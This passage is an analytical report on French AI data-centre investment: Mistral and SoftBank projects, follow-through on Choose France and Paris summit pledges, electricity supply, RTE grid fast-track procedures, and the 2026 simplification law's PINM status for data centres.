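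Mistral has several other projects, and the reports about them overlap:

| Site | Capacity (MW) | Reported plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 | Opening in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Les Ulis, south of Paris | 10 | Full operation in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Digital Realty's Paris South campus | 10 | Partnership announced in June 2026 |
| Sweden | 23 | €1.2 billion, opening in 2027 |

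The Les Ulis figures come from w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026), and the Swedish ones from heise online's *European AI Autonomy*. The Digital Realty cluster that Alsop (2026) describes in *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe* may be the same project as Les Ulis. Both are 10 MW projects south of Paris, and the announcements came four days apart.

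Even if the four sites are separate, they total only 87 MW. Mistral wants 200 MW by the end of 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030. Fouju is unlikely to help with the 2027 target, because its first buildings are due to open in early 2028.

Mistral's €4 billion budget for its programme in France and Sweden is also too small for these targets. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has estimated that a gigawatt of computing costs about $50 billion (€43 billion), according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. At that price, 200 MW would cost nearly €9 billion. Renting buildings instead of owning them would reduce the cost, but Mistral would still need outside funding.

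In July Microsoft agreed to a deal worth several billion dollars to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity. The money pays for Nvidia chips, and Microsoft gets no shares in Mistral. In September Mistral raised another €3 billion from investors at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026).

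Mistral also sells computing capacity that it has not yet built. In August five European companies and institutions bought "European Compute Units", which commit them to spending money on Mistral's future capacity for about five years with no early exit. The buyers were the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, the Spanish travel-technology company Amadeus, and three French organisations: the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts. Mistral has not published the amounts, prices or delivery dates, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the construction these orders would support. ASML's order is weaker evidence of demand than the others because ASML led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in 2025 and benefits if Mistral succeeds.

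The French state now supports Mistral's computing in several ways. Bpifrance lent money for Mistral's chips and co-owns its future landlord. Caisse des Dépôts, one of Bpifrance's main shareholders, is a Mistral customer. This support makes it easier for Mistral to borrow, but public institutions would lose money in more than one way if the company failed.

### Direct public spending

The government's main source of public money for AI is France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan for industry and research. The government says more than €2.5 billion of it has gone to AI. That money has supported research and companies as well as computing, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of a data centre. If the state had spent all of that AI money on a site like Fouju, it would have bought about 75 MW of capacity.

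Each euro from France 2030 also comes with an average of €1.48 from other sources, mostly private investors, according to the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement's *Rapport d'activité 2025*. If AI projects follow that average, total spending would be about €6.2 billion, including €2.5 billion of public money. The report also lists the expansion of Jean Zay, a public supercomputer for researchers, among the achievements of 2025.

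A French consortium is also bidding to build one of the AI gigafactories that the EU plans to help finance. If the bid succeeds, it could add European public money to the total.

### The November summits for French companies

In 2025, Choose France added a second yearly event, for French companies. The first took place in Paris on 17 November. The Élysée's press kit, *Un Sommet pour l'investissement en France* (2025), lists 151 projects worth €30.4 billion. Companies had already announced 121 of them, and the other 30, worth nearly €10 billion, were new. The total included investments that companies had already made that year.

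The digital companies invited in 2025 included Mistral, the cloud provider OVH, Iliad's data-centre business Opcore, Data4, and Sesterce, SoftBank's partner at Le Bosquel. The June totals include money from Data4's owner, Brookfield, as foreign investment, so adding the June and November totals could count some Data4 projects twice.

The event on 23 November 2026 was the second edition for French companies, as Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) confirms. It brought together 273 projects worth €42.5 billion, of which 81, worth €14.9 billion, were new. The article names two data-centre projects:

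- Orange and Morrison's €3 billion joint venture, already public since July
- a €110 million data centre in Normandy by Calcore, which would buy electricity from a nearby biomass plant under a long-term contract

The joint venture would use Orange's existing infrastructure. If some of the venture's planned 400 MW is already running, its low cost per gigawatt understates what a new site would cost. The government gave neither the computing capacity nor an opening date for Calcore's project.

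The other digital projects in the article are much smaller. They include a €9 million funding round for Kwan-tek, which makes quantum sensors, and a medical AI project that receives more than €17 million from France 2030.

The two data-centre projects make up about 7% of the November total, compared with 86% for data centres at the foreign companies' summit in June. French companies are investing heavily in France, but mostly outside data centres. Their €14.9 billion of new projects is slightly more than the €13.4 billion that foreign companies pledged in June for projects other than data centres.

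### French money beside the foreign pledges

| Money | € billion | Comparable with the June data-centre pledges? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre pledges, June 2026 | 79.5 | – |
| French 26% of Campus AI's initial work at two sites | up to 4.0 | Yes, as a maximum, since loans would cover part; about half is already in the 79.5 |
| Orange and Morrison | 3.0 | Yes, but Morrison is from New Zealand |
| Mistral's programme, without Sweden | 2.8 | Yes, but it includes chips |
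| Calcore | 0.1 | Yes |
| France 2030 spending on AI | more than 2.5 | No, it covers more than computing |
| New projects, November 2026 | 14.9 | No, it covers all sectors |

The comparable French sums come to about €10 billion, an eighth of the June data-centre pledges. This overstates the French total by counting all of Orange and Morrison's money as French, but it also leaves out OVH, Opcore and other French operators, so the real figure may be higher. Those operators would have to be investing tens of billions of euros to close the gap.

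The result also depends on what counts as French. Ardian is based in Paris, and counting its €5 billion campus with Verne as French would raise the French total to about €15 billion. Adding Nebius, which is Dutch, would bring the European total to about €23 billion, roughly a quarter of the data-centre money considered here. But Ardian invests for clients and Nebius has taken $2 billion from Nvidia, so a company's nationality is only a rough guide to where its money comes from.

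Chips could reduce the French share further. SoftBank's first-phase budget does not include roughly €58 billion of hardware. If its tenants are American cloud or AI companies that bring their own chips, nearly all of that money would be foreign too.

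## What became of earlier pledges

Macron announced €109 billion of private AI investment at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and called the money "confirmés" (confirmed), according to the transcript on the French government information site Vie publique. He used the same word for the €93 billion at Choose France 16 months later. By December 2026 the Paris pledges were 22 months old, which is long enough for a serious project to have found land and applied for permits, but not for a large one to have opened.

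### The €109 billion from the Paris summit

Most of the money was for data centres, and €30 billion to €50 billion of it was to come from the United Arab Emirates, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025). The table lists six of the main pledges made at or around the summit.

| Investor | Pledge (€ billion) | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
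| United Arab Emirates, through MGX | 30 to 50 | Building permit for the first phase at Fouju, about €8 billion |
| Brookfield | 20 | Cambrai still at the planning stage in June, Escaudain in preliminary studies |
| Fluidstack | 10 | Withdrew in March 2026; SoftBank took over the site |
| Amazon | 6 | No separate update |
| Iliad | 3 | Part of a programme already under way in 2025 |
| Digital Realty | at least 2.3 | Agreed to host 10 MW for Mistral; no update on new buildings |

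The Emirati pledge has progressed furthest. The business magazine Managers described it as €50 billion for a single 1 GW campus. The developers later estimated that the finished campus at Fouju, by then planned at up to 1.4 GW, would cost €30 billion to €50 billion, the same range as the original pledge. The pledge was probably for the whole campus, so the second site announced in June 2026 would be additional. If so, a building permit covered between 16% and 27% of the pledged money after 18 months.

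Fluidstack left after 13 months, even though it had a site at Le Bosquel and the prospect of a fast grid connection. Its departure means the totals from the two summits overlap. Macron's €109 billion included Le Bosquel's gigawatt as Fluidstack's project, and his €93 billion included it again as SoftBank's.

The smaller pledges came mostly from companies that already ran data centres in France. Lennighan (2025) pointed out in *Iliad to spend €3 billion on AI* that Iliad, the French telecoms group, was describing investment already in progress, not a new deal. Amazon's €6 billion for cloud infrastructure may now be part of the €15 billion plan for France that it published in May 2026. Companies like these are fairly likely to spend what they promise, but they would probably have spent much of it without a summit.

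The three largest pledges total €80 billion if the Emirati pledge is counted at its maximum. By December 2026, about €8 billion of that was for projects with a building permit, and €10 billion had been dropped. The other €62 billion was for later phases, projects still under study or unnamed sites. None of the three investors had opened a data centre at the sites in the table, but the earliest opening date given for any surviving project was the end of 2027.

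### The government's count of secured sites

The government uses a more flattering measure. According to Business France, 13 companies announced data-centre investments at the Paris summit and at Choose France 2025, and 11 of them (85%) had secured at least one site a year later. Another passage in the same press kit puts the share at "more than 75%" and adds the November 2025 summit for French companies to the list of events, but still counts 13 companies. Ten out of 13 would be 77%, so this passage may come from an older count. Neither passage names the companies.

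A company that has secured a site has made real progress, because it has found suitable land and an owner or local authority willing to deal with it, and it can begin the studies it needs for a permit. But Business France does not define "secured", which could mean anything from a purchase to a preferred position in a tender, like SoftBank's at Bouchain. A company also counts the same whether it has secured one of five planned sites or all five. Securing a site does not show that a company has loans, tenants or permits. Fluidstack had also secured a site, and it is unclear whether the 11 companies include it.

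The figure is better evidence of the state's work. By June 2026 the government's data-centre task force was supporting 56 companies, so a site that loses its investor has a fair chance of finding another, as Le Bosquel did in less than three months.

The press kit's two figures for secured electrical capacity are harder to reconcile. One chapter gives 6 GW secured by developers "to date", and another gives a total of 15 GW "since the end of 2025". The smaller figure might cover only the projects announced at the 2025 summits, while the larger might cover every data-centre project in France with a grid reservation, and might also include power for later phases. Business France explains neither figure, so 6 GW is the safer one to use. Even 6 GW is nearly four times France's estimated AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2024, and it refers to reserved power rather than working data centres.

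### How many Choose France projects were finished

The clearest count of finished projects among the older Choose France pledges comes from the government, in DG Trésor's *Sommet Choose France* (2021), the press kit for the fourth summit. Officials had followed up 36 projects announced from 2018 to 2020.

| Status in June 2021 | Projects | € billion | Average per project (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
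| Complete | 20 | 2.3 | 115 |
| Under way | 14 | 4.2 | 300 |
| Abandoned | 1 | 0.009 | 9 |
| Not accounted for | 1 | – | – |
| Total | 36 | 6.5 | about 180 |

Between 17 and 41 months after the announcements, 56% of the projects were complete, but they accounted for 35% of the money because larger projects were taking longer. Nearly half of the money in projects still under way was for two cruise ships that the shipping company MSC had ordered for €2 billion. That was a customer's order rather than an investment in a French site. The 2026 press kit's yearly totals for the same three summits are €2 billion lower, so officials seem to have since removed the ships. Without them, about half of the money was in completed projects.

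A single abandoned project, worth €9 million, is an excellent result. But the government was marking its own work, and it had a generous idea of what to include:

- Ecolab's entry includes $25 million that the company spent in 2017, before the first summit.
- McKinsey's consists of hiring 100 to 120 people a year.
- Novartis accounts for €900 million, nearly 40% of the completed total, and two-thirds of that went on clinical research and a new headquarters.

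Other companies did build what they had promised. Toyota spent €300 million modernising its car factory at Onnaing, in the north, then announced a second model and another €100 million. Mars invested €70 million in its factory at Haguenau, in Alsace, to make M&M's for all of Europe. At a later summit Vorwerk, the German maker of the Thermomix food processor, promised a €57 million plant near Châteaudun with 74 jobs, according to DG Trésor. Macron cited one of its sites there as a model in June 2026, a few days after visiting it.

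His larger claim, that €87 billion had been "confirmed and delivered", was wrong when he made it. Nearly half of that money had been pledged only a year earlier, at the 2025 summit. It included €8.5 billion for Fouju, which did not yet have a building permit, and €10 billion for Brookfield's campus at Cambrai, which was still being planned. Together, the two projects make up 21% of the €87 billion.

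The government has not published a count like the one from 2021 for the later summits, so nobody can say how much of the rest companies have spent. The chapter on "tangible outcomes" in the 2026 press kit gives only the yearly totals and a map of company names. Eléonore Caroit, a member of parliament from Macron's party, asked for a monitoring system in May 2025, the day after that year's summit. In the exchange, published by the Assemblée nationale as *Sommet Choose France*, the trade minister, Laurent Saint-Martin, replied about taxes and red tape and did not take up the request.

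### Jobs and industrial output

Saint-Martin also told parliament that Choose France had brought more than 163,000 jobs since 2018. A year later, Macron put the figure for the same summits at more than 50,000. Neither explained how he had reached his number.

The lower figure of 50,000 jobs is easier to believe than 163,000. Business France told a parliamentary inquiry in March 2025 that it had recorded 15,231 foreign investment decisions since 2014, linked to about 429,000 jobs created or maintained (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 7*, 2025). The 231 Choose France announcements are equivalent to 1.5% of those decisions, yet 50,000 jobs would already be 12% of the jobs, and 163,000 would be 38%. The higher share is possible, since a few projects often account for most of the hiring. EY (2026) found that 5% of the foreign projects announced in France in 2025 brought half of the new jobs,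 mainly in logistics.

In its 2021 count, the government credited the first three summits with more than 11,000 jobs. Its examples include 10,000 temporary workers recruited by the staffing company Adecco in 2019, while the other examples with a stated number add up to about 700. If the total includes Adecco's recruits, most of the jobs were temporary.

Business France's own figures are also forecasts, because it records the jobs a company expects to create or keep within three years. The inquiry's rapporteur, Alexandre Loubet, said General Electric had promised to create 1,000 jobs when it bought into the French engineering company Alstom, but ended up cutting 1,000. The totals also do not subtract jobs lost to closures. Guillaume Basset of Business France told the same hearing that Bridgestone had to close a factory in either France or Italy and chose the French one. Nebius now plans about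 120 jobs at that site, in Béthune.

Economists have looked for the summits' effect in national statistics. Asterès (2024), a French consultancy, compared EY's count of investment decisions with industrial output and found no notable benefit up to then. Industry had added more than 100,000 jobs in seven years, but output had stagnated, so average output per worker had fallen. Sylvain Bersinger, its chief economist at the time, wrote on the news site Gomet that foreign direct investment in France had fallen in the pandemic, recovered and dropped again in 2023, with no steady rise over the decade. franceinfo's *Cela ne fait pas une dynamique industrielle* (2026), a review the public broadcaster published three days after the Versailles summit, was also cautious about the effect on the economy and jobs.

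These checks are independent of the government, but they do not measure how many projects companies completed. Choose France announcements up to 2023 came to about €32 billion. Many of the factories had not opened by then, and the pandemic and high energy prices affected output far more than these projects did. The Asterès findings are good evidence that the summits had not revived French industry, but they do little to show that companies broke their promises.

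### What to expect from much larger projects

The 36 projects in the 2021 count cost about €180 million on average. SoftBank's first phase would cost 250 times that average and about seven times the total for all 36. Many of the finished projects were extensions by companies such as Toyota and Mars, which already had a factory, a workforce and customers in France. SoftBank has to find lenders and tenants and build on land it does not yet control. The low abandonment rate from 2021 is therefore very weak evidence about SoftBank's chances.

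The three large pledges from the Paris summit are a closer match to SoftBank's plan. One of the three investors withdrew within 13 months, one appears to be running late, and one has kept to its timetable so far. Three cases are far too few to estimate a probability, but they suggest a plan this size can easily lose an investor or slip by a year or more. If SoftBank withdrew from a site, the state could probably find another developer, as it did at Le Bosquel, but the new company would need its own financing and customers, which would delay the opening.

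Fouju is a rough guide to how long a project takes when it goes well. Its building permit came 18 months after the Paris summit, and its first 240 MW should open about three years after the summit. RTE has promised the site 700 MW by the end of 2029, nearly five years after the pledge. At the same pace, SoftBank would have its first building permit around the end of 2027 and its first buildings in mid-2029. By spring 2031 it would have 700 MW each at Le Bosquel and Loon-Plage and the full 400 MW at Bouchain. The total of 1.8 GW would be 58% of the 3.1 GW it plans by 2031, and would come almost a year after the date Macron gave for finishing all the buildings.

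At Le Bosquel, SoftBank could move faster than the Fouju project, because the local authority was already preparing the land before SoftBank arrived and the law of May 2026 may shorten planning. But Fouju is the most successful of the large 2025 pledges and already has Mistral as a customer. SoftBank would have to match Fouju's pace at three sites at once, and none of them has a publicly announced tenant.

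## Electricity, grid connections and permits

The French state is putting little of its own money into the Choose France data centres. Its main contributions are low-carbon electricity and faster grid connections and permits, and it also supplies some of the land. In November 2026 EDF was setting up a unit to use its idle land, starting with former fossil-fuel power stations, according to La Lettre's *France's EDF plugs old power stations into data centre boom* (2026).

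The state can offer all this together because it owns EDF, and EDF owns just over half of RTE. But an independent regulator, the Commission de régulation de l'énergie (CRE), oversees what RTE charges, so the government can't simply give a favoured investor a free connection.

### How much electricity the data centres would use

Business France says that more than 95% of French electricity is low-carbon and that the country has the largest electricity surplus in the European Union. France produces roughly 540 TWh a year and exports just over 90 TWh more than it imports.

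One GW of data-centre capacity uses 8.76 TWh a year at full load. Data centres use less than that because they fill up gradually, keep some capacity in reserve and don't run every chip all the time. The expected draw at Fouju, 850 MW, is 61% of what the grid connection could eventually carry.

| Capacity | TWh a year at full load | At 80% | At 60% | Share of 90 TWh of exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
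| SoftBank's first phase, 3.1 GW | 27 | 22 | 16 | 18–30% |
| SoftBank's full plan, 5 GW | 44 | 35 | 26 | 29–49% |
| Secured by developers by June 2026, 6 GW | 53 | 42 | 32 | 35–58% |
| All data-centre reservations in October 2026, 21 GW | 184 | 147 | 110 | 123–204% |

The figure in the last row comes from Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), a news article on the power that data-centre projects have reserved. Reservations totalled 5 GW at the end of 2024, 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026. The November figure is close to 15 GW, the higher of Business France's two totals for secured capacity, which suggests that the 15 GW covers every data-centre reservation in the country.

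France's electricity surplus is easily large enough for SoftBank's data centres. It would not cover every project that has reserved a grid connection, even at 60% load, but many of those projects will never be built.

These estimates assume that SoftBank's gigawatts include cooling and other overheads. They probably do, because RTE's planned connection at Le Bosquel is 1,000 MW, the same as the campus's announced size. If SoftBank was counting only the computers, and its sites were as efficient as Data4 expects Escaudain to be, the first phase would use about 33 TWh at full load.

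The surplus will also change. Business France expects output to grow by 2% a year, or about 11 TWh, which would cover the whole first phase within three years. But the government also wants drivers, households and factories to switch from fossil fuels to electricity, which would use some of that growth. EDF does not expect to start the first of its next series of reactors until 2038. Output can also fall, as it did in 2022, when EDF shut many reactors to check for corrosion and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over 40 years.

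Business France is only partly right to argue that hosting data centres in France reduces the carbon footprint of the world's digital infrastructure, because French electricity exports replace power from gas and coal plants in neighbouring countries. If a data centre uses power that France would have exported, some of those plants have to run more. At the extreme, replacing all 27 TWh with electricity from gas would emit about 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The climate benefit is clearer when the cross-border lines are full, or when EDF would otherwise have turned its reactors down for lack of buyers.

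### Why a yearly surplus does not guarantee power in winter

Exports of 90 TWh a year average about 10 GW, but the surplus varies from hour to hour. France exports heavily on mild, sunny days but has much less to spare on cold evenings, when it sometimes imports. Many French homes have electric heating, so demand rises by roughly 2.4 GW for every degree the temperature drops. Demand reached a record 102 GW in February 2012, about twice today's average.

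Data centres run day and night, so they add to demand even when it is already at its highest. At full load, SoftBank's first phase would add as much to a winter peak as a temperature drop of 1.3°C, and its full plan as much as a drop of 2°C. RTE already handles larger swings every winter. If developers built all 21 GW, the extra demand would be about 13 GW even at 60% load, which is more than the average surplus. France would then need more power stations, batteries or imports for cold spells, or customers willing to cut their use.

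Some data centres could cut their use of grid electricity. An operator can pause the training of an AI model for a few hours, but can't easily pause a service that people are using. The operator could also switch to backup generators, but these usually burn diesel, and residents near Fouju already object to the 613 planned there.

### What the data centres will pay for power

The investors on the Choose France list have not published what they will pay for electricity. Until the end of 2025, a regulated scheme made EDF sell part of its nuclear output to rival suppliers at €42 per megawatt-hour. Since it ended, data centres have had to buy at market prices, either directly or through a supplier, or negotiate a long-term contract with EDF.

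Data4, for example, has a contract with EDF for a 40 MW share of nuclear output, but this should supply an average of 26 MW over the year because reactors stop for maintenance and refuelling. A customer with this kind of contract still has to buy electricity elsewhere when its share falls short.

In 2023 EDF and the government agreed to aim for an average price of about €70 per MWh for nuclear power. At that price, electricity for the first phase of SoftBank's data centres would cost roughly €1.9 billion a year at full load, before grid charges and taxes. Each €10 per MWh off the price would cut the bill by about €270 million a year.

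The chips would cost far more than the electricity. Filling the first phase with hardware would take roughly €58 billion on top of SoftBank's budget. Spread over five years, that is nearly €12 billion a year, about six times the electricity bill. An investor would therefore usually gain more from getting power a year earlier than from a modest discount on it. This makes RTE's fast-track procedure at least as important to the French offer as cheap nuclear power.

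Critics believe the state is also offering favourable prices. François Ruffin is a left-wing presidential candidate whose constituency is in the Somme, as is Le Bosquel. In Nous Président !'s campaign document *Plan DATA CENTERS* (2026), he attacks "tarifs de faveur" (preferential rates) and a cut in the excise duty on data centres' electricity.

Since 2019 France has taxed large data centres' electricity at a reduced rate, initially €12 per MWh. The allegation of preferential rates is harder to judge without published contracts.

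### How the fast-track connection works

RTE designed the fast-track procedure for sites that need more than 400 MW and can connect directly to its 400-kilovolt network. Lines at this voltage, the highest in France, carry electricity between regions. A site next to a line with spare capacity may need little more than a substation and a short link.

Normally a company finds land and then asks RTE how long a connection will take. Under the fast-track procedure, the state starts with the grid:

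1. The government and RTE look for places where the 400-kilovolt network has room and there is enough land for a large campus.
2. The government asks RTE to open the procedure for a site.
3. A developer obtains rights to the land and signs a connection contract with RTE. Some developers are already in place before the procedure opens.
4. RTE builds the connection and supplies power in stages.

Business France lists five initial sites and expects RTE to connect them by 2028 or 2029.

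| Site | Region | Initial capacity (MW) | Developer or landowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Bosquel | Hauts-de-France | 1,000 | SoftBank and Sesterce |
| Escaudain | Hauts-de-France | 700 | Data4, for Brookfield |
| Port of Dunkirk | Hauts-de-France | 700 | unclear |
| Fouju | Île-de-France | 700 | Campus AI |
| Former Montereau power station | Île-de-France | 700 | EDF's land |
| Total | | 3,800 | |

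Even if the 700 MW at Dunkirk is for SoftBank, the June list covers little more than half of the company's first phase. Bouchain is not on the list, and Loon-Plage would need about 1,700 MW. The 1.3 GW project that received fast-track status in November may account for most of the first-phase capacity missing from the list.

Fouju has the clearest published timetable. RTE is due to supply the campus's first power at the end of 2027, and the campus should be ready to use it soon after.

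The grid connection at Escaudain could be ready before Data4's first building, which won't open until 2030 at the earliest. If RTE meets its own target, much of the 700 MW will go unused for a year or longer while other companies wait for connections.

### Who pays for the lines

Libnanews' *Centres de données* (2026) puts the grid connection for Google's planned site at Étrechet, in central France, at an estimated €125 million and divides that spending into three kinds. In general, a developer pays for the electrical equipment on its own land and for most of the work that links it to the grid. RTE recovers the cost of strengthening the wider network through TURPE, a tariff that all electricity users pay in their bills.

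Connecting a large campus to the grid is a small part of its cost. If each of SoftBank's three sites cost as much to connect as Étrechet, the total would be €375 million, less than 1% of the cost of the first phase. Other electricity users would pay more if RTE strengthened the network for a data centre that opened late, used less power than planned or was never built, because the tariff income from that customer would be too small to cover the work.

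RTE can shorten the wait for grid connections by building before its customers have committed, but this increases the financial risk. In the industrial area of Fos-Lavéra, near Marseille, CRE has approved early connection works that several large consumers will share. Sharing makes each connection cheaper if all of them go ahead with their projects. If some drop out, the remaining companies or the public will have to cover their share of the cost.

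Under the simplification bill that Parliament passed in April 2026, a large industrial or digital project may have to pay an extra contribution in return for unlimited access to its power. The money would fund the steps RTE takes to run the network around a bottleneck, such as paying a power station to produce more. RTE would propose how to calculate the charge, and CRE would have to approve it. Data centres would then pay for part of the strain they cause, but the word "may" in the text published by the Sénat, the upper house, leaves room for exceptions.

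### The queue for connections

More than 200 industrial projects, totalling about 33 GW, are waiting for a high-voltage connection, according to AtmoGreen Studio's *Raccordement au réseau*, a summary of RTE's planned reforms. If the 33 GW includes all the data-centre reservations, data centres make up nearly two-thirds of it.

Waits for power are longest around Paris, where data centres have clustered for decades to be near customers and fibre-optic networks. Île-de-France has 44% of the country's data centres, according to AtmoGreen Studio's *Data centers en Île-de-France*. Loupia (2026) reported for the technology site Clubic that operators in the most crowded parts of the region wait up to nine years for power, longer than it takes them to get permits and build. A company that applied there in December 2026 might not get power until the end of 2035, while a fast-track site could have it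 by 2030.

Verne and Ardian plan a 500 MW campus near Paris and want to open half of it by 2030. As of June, they had not named a site. If they choose one in a crowded part of the grid, they could meet the 2030 date only with a fast-track connection or by taking over capacity that someone else had reserved.

Phantom projects, which hold a place or a reservation but may never go ahead, make the queue longer. Loupia cites a warning about them from the Institut Paris Region, the region's planning agency. Developers have good reason to apply early, since land with a guaranteed connection is worth much more than land without one. They can also apply in several places and build in only one, but RTE has to plan its network as if every project might be built.

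A new developer can take over reserved capacity, as SoftBank did when it replaced Fluidstack at Le Bosquel, but finding one might take much longer at a less attractive site.

RTE has traditionally connected customers to the grid in the order they applied. It plans to switch in early 2027 to "first ready, first served", which would give priority to projects that are further along. It also plans zones that are ready for connection, where steelworks, battery factories and data centres could get power sooner. Special plans for Île-de-France are in preparation, but the details were not public in October.

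The reform should help with phantom projects, but much depends on how RTE defines "ready". If it requires permits and financing, serious developers could get stuck, because lenders and customers want a connection date before they commit. If a land option and a feasibility study are enough, speculators can qualify too. Fouju, which has permits, a contractor and a first tenant, would do well under a strict definition, while SoftBank's sites would do much worse.

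### Who may have to wait longer

A fast-track connection for a data centre can delay other companies where the local network has little spare capacity, because giving the data centre 700 MW leaves less for them. LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026) reports a warning from The Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, that data centres are starting to compete with industrial projects that would cut emissions.

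Dunkirk is the most obvious place for such a conflict. It has a new battery industry and a large steelworks that can cut its emissions by replacing coal with electricity. The government wants both, as well as data centres.

The April text gives the energy minister more say over the outcome by letting the minister ask RTE to reserve enough capacity on particular lines or substations for industrial and digital projects that use a lot of electricity. This could stop a data centre from taking capacity that a steelworks needs, or the reverse. The Constitutional Council struck down paragraph IV of article 35 but apparently left paragraph V, which contains this power, in place.

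### What PINM status changes

In 2023, Parliament created the status of "project of major national interest" (PINM) for large industrial projects. The law of 26 May 2026 extends it to data centres. Under the April text, the government can grant the status by decree to a data centre of particular importance to the digital transition, the ecological transition or national sovereignty. It must consider the project's purpose and scale, including the investment, the installed power and any support for competitive domestic industries.

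The criteria set no minimum size and don't require a French owner. A foreign-owned campus with American tenants could therefore qualify based on its investment and power alone.

| Step | Usual procedure | With PINM status |
|---|---|---|
| Land-use plan | The local authority changes it | The state can change it |
| Building permit | The mayor usually issues it | The state can issue it with the local authority's agreement |
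| Height | The building must follow the local plan | The authority can grant an exemption, within limits set by decree |
| Grid connection | The project takes its place in the queue | The project can get priority or a faster procedure |
| Protected species | The developer must justify an exemption | No direct change for data centres |

The authorities can now refuse a building permit for a data centre in an area with long-term pressure on its water supply. They do not have to, so the safeguard is weak if the same government has just declared the project to be of major national interest.

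### The rules on protected species

Business France told investors at Choose France that PINM status "ensures dispensations from protected species restrictions can be obtained". *Loi n° 2026-403 du 26 mai 2026 de simplification*, the ecology ministry's summary of the law, contradicts this.

A developer whose project would harm a protected species or its habitat normally has to show that there is no satisfactory alternative, that the project won't threaten the species' survival in the area, and that it is justified by one of a few accepted reasons. For a data centre, the most likely reason is an "imperative reason of overriding public interest". An industrial project can have this public interest recognised early, as part of its PINM status, but according to the ministry a data centre can't.

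However, article 36 of the same law now lets the state recognise an overriding public interest for any project that it has formally declared to be in the general interest or of public utility. Previously, only certain types of project could use this procedure. A data centre could therefore still get early recognition, but through a separate decision.

The ministry is a more reliable source than Business France because it deals with the details of the law, while Business France was promoting France to investors. A developer that takes the article 36 route must still meet the other two conditions. At Fouju, the developers dealt with a protected bird partly by changing the project's boundaries, and developers elsewhere may have to do the same.

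### The Constitutional Council's ruling

The bill had 28 articles when the government introduced it in April 2024 and 84 when Parliament passed it two years later. Left-wing and centrist members of parliament referred it to the Constitutional Council, which checks laws against the constitution before they take effect.

On 21 May 2026 the Constitutional Council struck down 23 articles in full and parts of two others, according to CNGTC's *Loi de simplification de la vie économique*, a briefing on business law. Many had been added by amendments with no real link to the original bill, which the French constitution forbids.

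*Centres de données (data centers)* (Gossement, 2026), an environmental lawyer's analysis of the final law, confirms that the data-centre provisions in article 35 mostly survived. The Constitutional Council removed the article's paragraph on France's limits on building over natural land and farmland, according to *Conseil constitutionnel, decisione n. 2026-903 DC del 21 maggio 2026* (Corte costituzionale, 2026), a note by the research service of Italy's constitutional court. That paragraph would have kept some major industrial projects from counting towards the limits and let local authorities exceed their own targets by 20% without giving a reason.

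The loss could matter at sites like Fouju and Le Bosquel, each of which would cover about 70 hectares, mostly farmland. A local authority with a tight limit may have to give up other building projects to make room for a data centre. But the Council objected to how Parliament had added the paragraph, not to its content, so Parliament could pass it again in a separate law.

The official journal published the law on 27 May, five days before Choose France. Some provisions needed further decrees. The government has to issue one for each data centre that receives PINM status, and another to set the limits of the height exemption. The ministry also expected a text on how older projects could have their public interest recognised after the fact. Article 36 applied to new projects immediately.

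### The argument over local control

Opponents had fought the data-centre article since it was article 15 of the bill. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net argued in *« Simplification » Bill* (2025) that the article would let the government impose giant data centres on local areas and weaken planning rules, environmental law and public participation. The group and its allies wanted Parliament to delete the article and pause construction of large data centres for two years.

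*PLUG BABY PLUG* (2026), a report by a working group on electrification in the digital sector, proposed that the state go further and create a single fast track for the whole project, covering permits as well as the grid connection. The economic affairs committee of the Sénat also supported PINM status. In February 2026 it rejected a separate bill to regulate where data centres are built, because it thought French and European rules already largely covered planning, water use and waste heat.

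The state can change the land-use plan itself, but the building permit still requires the local authority's agreement, so La Quadrature du Net's charge that the state can impose a data centre is only partly right. EGE (2026), a report from the École de guerre économique, a Paris business school, argues more precisely that PINM status takes bargaining power away from local officials. A mayor who controls the timetable can ask a developer for local jobs or free heat for a swimming pool, but the developer has less reason to agree if the state can change the plan without the mayor.

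As a remedy, the school proposes a compulsory agreement between the state, the municipality and the operator, with measurable commitments on local jobs, the reuse of heat and the publication of energy use. The agreement would cost a company like SoftBank little and might prevent some of the opposition that the faster procedures are likely to provoke.

### How opponents can go to court

Opponents of a project with PINM status can still bring legal challenges against the decree that grants the status, the change to the land-use plan, the building permit and the environmental permit. Each challenge has its own deadline and legal tests, so a project with a valid building permit can still lose its environmental permit.

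Under Article 36, opponents can dispute an overriding public interest only by challenging the decision that recognised it, whether that is the original declaration or a later act. They can't raise the issue again when the developer receives its exemption from the protected-species rules. Residents may therefore have to go to court early, before they know exactly how the project will affect wildlife. They can still argue later that the developer had a better alternative or that the damage to the species is too great.

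As at Fouju, a legal challenge does not normally stop construction, but banks often wait until a permit is safe from challenge before they release large loans. A developer with enough cash of its own can start building without those loans. SoftBank needs outside lenders for its three sites, so a court case could delay its financing even while the law allows work to continue.

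## The criticism that France relies on foreign capital

On the first day of the G7 summit, Stanciuc's headline described Macron's AI pitch as "built on other people's billions". French critics object less to the foreign money itself than to the consequences they expect: outsiders would decide who uses the computing power, most of the income would leave the country, and France will need the electricity for other things.

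Nobody disputes that foreign companies dominate French data centre projects. A National Assembly inquiry into France's digital dependence found that non-European companies account for more than 90% of the grid capacity reserved for data centres, according to *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) on the environmental news site Bon Pote. Breizh-Info reported that in November The Shift Project put French companies' share at 9%. That is about 1.9 GW of the 21 GW reserved by October.

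The two figures are nearly complementary and may come from the same data, so the second adds little to the first. They also depend on how projects with mixed ownership are counted. French shareholders own 26% of the Fouju campus, which could eventually draw 1.4 GW. If the 9% includes Fouju, it alone could make up most of the French share.

### Who controls the computing

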